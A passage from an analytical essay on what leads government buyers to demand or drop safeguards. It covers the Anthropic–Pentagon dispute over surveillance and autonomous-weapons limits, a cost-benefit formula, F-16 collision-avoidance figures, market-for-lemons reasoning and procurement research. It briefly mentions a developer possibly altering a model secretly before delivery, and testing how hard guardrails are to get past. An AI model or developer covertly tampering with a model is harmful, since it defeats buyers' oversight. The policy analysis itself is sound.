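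The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Testing cannot rule this out completely. But any developer could do the same, and a licence for all lawful uses would not prevent it. The concern is a good reason to test models thoroughly and to have more than one supplier.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The two sides were still exchanging drafts in March and could have dealt with this by writing exceptions into the contract in advance.

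### The developers' case

Amodei argued that the law has not kept up with what AI can do. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across the whole population. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this for as long as it remained legal.

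Congress can change the law, and a company's policy is a poor substitute because it applies only to that company's customers and the company can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic, for example, agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions. But until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits on such surveillance.

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, was that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

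The Pentagon can reply that it is better placed to judge because it knows the mission, can test the model under realistic conditions and is responsible for the result. A flat ban can also go out of date as models improve, so a better term might allow the use once the system has passed an agreed test. But the Pentagon sharply cut the staff of its independent testing office in 2025, which makes it harder to rely on its judgement alone. The developer may also know about failures that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

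The two sides therefore have more room to compromise on reliability than on surveillance. They could agree to test whether a weapon identifies its targets correctly, but testing can't settle how much the government should know about its citizens.

### How buying power can work against a safeguard

Unlike the fuel-truck sensor, which would cost its buyer money, Anthropic's limits restricted what the Pentagon could do. Many of the people they protected had no part in the negotiations, such as Americans whose records the government might combine, or civilians near a weapon that picks the wrong target. An unreliable weapon would also endanger soldiers, so the Pentagon had some reason of its own to want the limit on weapons, but much less reason to want the limit on surveillance.

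A large customer can also get a contractual limit removed more easily than it can get a new safeguard built. Deleting a sentence from a usage policy requires no engineering, unlike building an A1 computer. The developer can drop the limit for the government alone, so other customers need not notice. The government's small share of a developer's revenue makes it hard to demand changes to the main product, but it matters much less when the government only wants a limit removed.

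The government's threats also went well beyond its own purchases. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. But Hegseth's ban applied to every company that did business with the military, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. Anthropic feared the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The California district court found that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban.

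The Washington ruling leaves the Pentagon with a narrower but still considerable threat to use against developers. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic is a party to the case, but an industry association has similar concerns. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, a developer considering a limit on military use will have to allow for possibly being designated a supply-chain risk as well as losing the sale.

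Competition weakens such limits further. If one developer forbids a use and three others permit it, the buyer can switch, and the people the limit protected are no safer. A developer could reasonably conclude that it would do more good by accepting the Pentagon's terms and keeping whatever technical safeguards it can. Anthropic could answer that if every developer reasons this way, no limit will survive. A law against the use would avoid the problem, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

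## What makes a buyer demand a safeguard

The Pentagon had little to gain from Anthropic's limit on surveillance, which mainly protected other people. A simple calculation captures this problem. An office gains from requiring a safeguard when

s × q × L × e > C

The chance of the harm over the product's life is q, L is the loss if it happens, and e is the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents. C is the full cost, including the price, any lost performance and the testing. The share of the loss that falls on the office making the decision is s. Research can raise e or lower C, but a laboratory usually cannot influence s.

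### What the F-16 figures imply

In 2012 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 14 aircraft and $530 million over the remaining life of its F-16s. About 640 aircraft were due to get the system, according to Fabara, so the projected saving was roughly $828,000 per aircraft. The projection implies a 2.2 percent chance that the system would save any given F-16 (q × e) and a loss of about $38 million for each crash (L). The projection lists ten saved lives separately, so the $530 million probably doesn't include them. Valuing each life at $10 million, for illustration, would add about $156,000 per aircraft.

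An office that bore the whole loss (s = 1) should have been willing to pay up to $828,000 per aircraft. Suppose instead that the manager who decides will stay in the job for three of the fleet's remaining twenty years, and that the manager's budget would bear a third of the cost of a crash. The manager's share is then 3/20 × 1/3, or 0.05, so the system is worth only about $41,000 per aircraft to the manager. If it costs $200,000 per aircraft, the Air Force as a whole would gain about $628,000 on each one, but the manager would lose about $159,000. The manager would have to bear about 24 percent of the loss to break even on the purchase.

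That break-even share is the cost divided by the total benefit, so a manager who bears little of the loss can still approve a safeguard with a very high return. At the 23 to 1 return Skoog claimed for Auto GCAS, the break-even share is only 4.3 percent, and even the manager in this example would narrowly approve. Yet the Air Force did not fund production of the system for years after the demonstrations. The offices involved may have borne an even smaller share of the loss, or expected a much higher cost. They also did not have Skoog's estimate, which dates from 2009.

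### Changing who bears the loss

A target can raise s without any change to the aircraft. Jessica Peterson, who led flight dynamics work on Auto GCAS, told Fabara that the programme was a direct response to the Pentagon's accident target. A target can make a crash count against a manager, for example at promotion time, even though the manager does not pay for it. But a target covers only the harm that someone has decided to count, so an accident target does not help a disability claimant whom an agency's software wrongly rejects.

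Liability makes the decision-maker pay directly for losses. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, compared bank card fraud in the United States and Britain. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying.

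The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, although the formula predicts that they would spend less because they bore less of the loss. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries' banks presumably differed in other ways too, but the case suggests that liability affects how well people use a safeguard as well as whether they buy one. A ministry that fitted the fuel-truck sensor but was never liable for injuries might let it fall into disrepair.

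The review gives other examples of a low s. A computer owner might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their machine to attack someone else's website. Hospital directors and insurers, who buy medical records systems, care more than patients do about accounts and cost control, and less about privacy. Anderson and Moore cite legal theorists' long-standing principle that liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk.

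Insurance turns a rare loss into a regular premium, which a buyer can reduce by fitting the safeguard. New York's discount for cars with air bags worked this way. But insurers must be able to price the risk. In 2006, the market for insurance against computer attacks was still small, partly because a single flaw in widely used software could affect many policyholders at once. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable for its software's flaws. An AI model that many organisations use would presumably pose a similar problem. The federal government also generally covers its own losses instead of buying insurance, so the manager of a military truck programme would not get an insurer's discount.

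### When the buyer cannot tell which safeguard works

A buyer who bears the whole loss may still refuse to pay for protection if every seller claims to offer it and the buyer cannot check. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this can destroy a market.

In his model, the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so a sale at the right price would benefit both sides. But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price p between 0 and 2, owners offer only cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so buyers will not pay p. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold.

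Anderson and Moore applied the idea to software. Customers could not tell secure programs from insecure ones, so they would not pay extra for security, and companies could not recover what they spent on it. In the formula, the buyer does not know e. A contracting officer comparing several AI models that all supposedly resist attack is in much the same position.

Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Certificates are another, but they can make matters worse if companies choose whether to buy them. Anderson and Moore cite research which found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor. Dishonest companies had more reason to buy a certificate, and any company could look for the least demanding certifier. The Orange Book avoided this problem because the government did the testing itself.

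Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security products know as little as their customers. Anderson and Moore accept that this is often so. A guarantee can reveal which products are good if sellers know, because a guarantee on a bad product would be expensive to honour. If nobody knows, a guarantee only moves the risk to the seller, and someone still has to pay for a proper test. Many AI safeguards are probably closer to this second case, since developers are still looking for reliable ways to test agents.

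Such a test could set a minimum cost for defeating the safeguard. Some banking standards did this for card terminals, specifying a minimum cost for various kinds of attack. An agency could similarly require that skilled testers need at least a certain amount of time or money to get past a model's guardrails. That minimum would be the pass mark, which GARD's Armory software leaves the buyer to set. The agency would have to repeat the test regularly, because attacks tend to get cheaper.

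### Keeping a requirement in the contract

A manager may agree that a sensor would save money in the long run but have no budget for it this year. The companies that GAO visited in 2006 dealt with this by gradually moving management and funding from the laboratory to the product line as a technology became ready, so that by the end of the transition the people who would use it were already paying for it.

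The requirement also needs someone to defend it during the purchase. The National Academies found that computer sellers sometimes challenged strong security requirements, arguing that they limited competition. When budgets were tight, an agency might list security as an option that would not count in choosing the winner. Sellers took this to mean the agency was not serious about security.

Such challenges are less likely to succeed when several companies are willing to sell. Five companies competed to design the NSA's secure telephone, for example. But competition strengthens the buyer whether or not it wants a safeguard. It helped the NSA get a better one, and it later helped the Pentagon do without a developer that insisted on keeping two limits. Competition can also reduce the reward for introducing a safeguard first. In 1990, a company that introduced a secure computer product could charge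 extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same features from every seller.

Waivers add another term to the calculation. If getting a waiver costs an office w in effort, delay and embarrassment, the office will comply when

s × q × L × e + w > C

A manager who counts only $41,000 of the benefit against a cost of $200,000 will seek a waiver unless getting one costs more than about $159,000 per aircraft. A short form signed by a colleague costs far less than that. Requiring officials to publish each waiver, or to get it from someone outside the programme, raises the cost of a waiver. So does setting an expiry date, because the office then has to apply again.

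### The cases compared

The table compares 15 episodes. "Owner with money" means one office could impose the requirement and pay for it, either directly or through the purchase price. A dash means there was no firm requirement to avoid. The entries are judgements, and a few could reasonably be different.

| Case | Decision-maker bears the loss | Usable test | Owner with money | Several sellers | Hard to avoid | Result |
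|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, Air Force, 2001–02 | Weakly | Yes | No | No | – | Stalled |
| Auto GCAS, Air Force, from 2006 | Yes, through a target | Yes | Yes | No | – | Adopted |
| Auto GCAS, Navy, to 2024 | At first, through the same target | Partly | No | No | – | Stalled |
| C2 computers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Adopted |
| A1 computers | Partly | Slow | No | Few | – | Rarely bought |
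| Secure telephones | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | – | Adopted |
| Minicars research car | No | Yes | No | No | – | Not adopted |
| Alcohol sensors | No | No | No | No | – | Not adopted |
| Air bags in federal Ford Tempos | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | – | Adopted |
| Automatic braking, 2016 promise | Partly, through ratings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Adopted |
| Speed limiters on London buses | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
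| GARD's tests for AI | Unclear | No pass mark | No | – | – | No known requirement |
| GSA's data terms for AI | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In new contracts |
| Contract limits on AI errors that harm claimants | No | No pass mark | No | Yes | No | Apparently rare |
| Anthropic's two limits | Mostly no | Partly | No | Yes | No | Removed |

Having an owner with money best distinguishes the safeguards that buyers adopted from the rest. Five of the seven adopted safeguards had one, and none of the other eight did. All seven also had at least a reasonable test, so a usable test looks necessary, but it was not enough for Auto GCAS in 2001 or for the Minicars car. Having several sellers mattered less than might be expected, since the Air Force and GSA each went ahead with a single supplier.

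This result is partly circular, because an office that has written a requirement and found the money has almost adopted the safeguard already. How an office becomes that owner is a more useful question. The Air Force's accident target led to the council that paid to start its programme, and GSA wrote strong data terms because the data was the government's own. An office that shares in the loss therefore seems to have a reason to become the owner, but it may take years to do so. The Air Force's programme received its first money about three years after the accident target, and more than twenty years passed before the Navy asked for much.

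Automatic braking and C2 do not fit the pattern well. No single office was responsible for the automatic braking requirement, and carmakers could have refused to make the promise. Exceptions to C2 were easy to get, and it had no special budget. In both cases the safeguard was cheap for the seller to add to an ordinary product, and the first standard was modest. When the cost, C, is very low, bearing even a small share of the loss can be enough to prompt adoption. The nuclear-risk classifier is not in the table because it needed no buyer.

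The cases provide little evidence about how waivers affect adoption. Only the London bus rule was clearly hard to avoid, and C2 spread despite generous exceptions. Strict limits on waivers probably matter most for expensive safeguards such as A1, but there was no firm A1 requirement to waive.

### What studies of public purchasing found

Economic research on how government purchases affect new products gives some indication of what a safeguard requirement might do. Edler and Georghiou (2007), in *Public procurement and innovation*, argued that governments had paid too little attention to demand as a source of innovation. They identified three ways public buyers can help, which Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer (2026) explain in *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity*. A public buyer can provide a market large enough for a company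 to expand production, make an investment more profitable and less risky, and reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know. The buyers of secure telephones did at least the first two, while the Orange Book was mainly an attempt at the third.

A 2009 reform let German agencies use innovative features as criteria when choosing a supplier. Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2020), in *Public Procurement of Innovation*, analysed 3,410 firms and found that contracts with such criteria increased the winners' sales of new products and services, while contracts without them had no comparable effect. The increase came to 13 billion euros in 2012, or 0.37 percent of German GDP, according to *Public Procurement Can Speed up Innovation*, a summary from the German economic research institute ZEW.

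But the gains came mainly from improvements to existing kinds of product, and the reform had no significant effect on products new to the market. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) found a similar pattern among German firms. Greater exposure to public contracts was associated with slightly fewer products new to the market and slightly more revenue from existing ones. The Orange Book had the same kind of result with its C2 and A1 classes.

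A buyer that chooses on price alone gives sellers no reason to offer anything better than the minimum. Krieger and colleagues found that German firms that had won price-only contracts had 11.7 percent lower sales from new products and 4.7 percent higher sales from established ones. Price-only contracts made up about 61 percent of the tenders in a Europe-wide database in 2019. Adding other criteria helped up to a point, beyond which longer lists went with less innovation. Between 18.5 and 27.4 percent of the firms that won contracts with added criteria faced lists beyond that point.

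The study compared each firm with itself over time, so permanent differences between firms cannot explain the result. But a firm whose new products were already failing might have turned to price-only contracts, which would make those contracts look more harmful than they were. Even so, an agency that wants a safeguard would probably do better to give it substantial weight in a short list of criteria than to add it to a long one. The agency also needs staff who can check the seller's claims. In a survey of more than 700 German public buyers, lack of expertise and difficulty in verifying compliance were major obstacles to using environmental criteria.

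Among the Air Force research awards that Van Reenen and colleagues studied, only the open ones led to more new technology. A buyer can still specify what a product must achieve while leaving the method open, which is consistent with both this finding and the German results. Krieger and colleagues call this functional procurement. A ministry could require a fuel truck to stop before it hits a person-sized dummy, in daylight and in darkness, without specifying whether its sensor uses radar or a camera.

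### Whether one buyer's requirement spreads

The strongest evidence that a public requirement can change private purchases comes from green buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared Californian cities that adopted green standards for their own buildings, but did not impose them on private developers, with other cities of similar size, population and environmental preferences. They counted the private projects registered under LEED, a voluntary environmental standard. LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in the cities with the rules, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*. It also spread faster in neighbouring cities.

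The likely reason is that developers had been waiting for architects and contractors to learn the standard, while the architects and contractors had been waiting for customers. The cities guaranteed some demand, and more local professionals then became accredited. If the rules had mainly raised awareness, they should have worked better in places with more environmentally minded residents, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

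NHTSA and the carmakers are in a similar standoff over alcohol sensors. A government order for a few thousand cars with the sensors might help, as its order of Ford Tempos with air bags did, but it could not fix a sensor that is inaccurate.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys only a small share of the product or where other buyers gain little directly. Governments accounted for about 26 percent of American spending on building maintenance and repair, by one estimate they cite, which is far more than the Pentagon's share of a large AI developer's revenue. Green buildings also save energy and earn higher rents, while a limit on wrongly rejected benefit claims would give most private customers no comparable advantage.

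A government can also promise to buy a product before it exists. *Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2023) describes how governments committed to buying a set number of vaccine doses at a fixed price if the vaccine worked, which gave manufacturers a reason to build factories early. A defence ministry could make a similar promise for 5,000 truck sensors, provided it had first agreed on a test. By contrast, one European procedure pays at least two suppliers to develop competing prototypes, then holds a separate competition for the production contract. This keeps prices down and lets other companies compete, but the developers have no guarantee of a sale, much like the firms that build American defence prototypes.

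None of these studies measured safety, and a firm can sell more new products without preventing any injuries. *Public procurement as an innovation policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2025), a later version of the survey, concludes that public purchasing can effectively encourage innovation but that a solid assessment needs more research.

### Objections to the comparison

The fifteen episodes are a small sample and were not chosen at random. People write about safeguards that saved many lives or failed expensively, while a sensor that a research office shelved may leave no public record. If many of those forgotten safeguards had an owner with money, the pattern in the table would be much weaker. GAO's review of the Rapid Innovation Program gives some reason to doubt that they did, since the most common obstacle there was the lack of a committed user, but most of those projects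 were not safeguards. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to find an owner wherever a safeguard succeeded.

Accidents and new rules also tend to coincide. Rumsfeld's order followed a bad year for aviation, so officials may have been reacting to the crashes as much as to the target. Accident rates often fall after an unusually bad year anyway, which can make a new target look more effective than it is. But crashes alone had not been enough in the 1990s, when the Air Force let funding for Auto GCAS run out.

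The most serious objection is that technical maturity could explain both why a safeguard has an owner and why it is adopted. A finished technology with good test results attracts money, so having an owner may just be a sign that the safeguard was ready. This explains the case of the alcohol sensors well, which have neither a rule nor sufficient accuracy. It explains military equipment in general less well. In a 2006 review of 52 major weapon programmes, GAO found that 90 percent had started with immature technology, and that a third still had some when production began. The armed forces evidently buy immature technology when they want the capability enough. Maturity also does little to explain why the Navy waited so long after Auto GCAS was working on Air Force jets.
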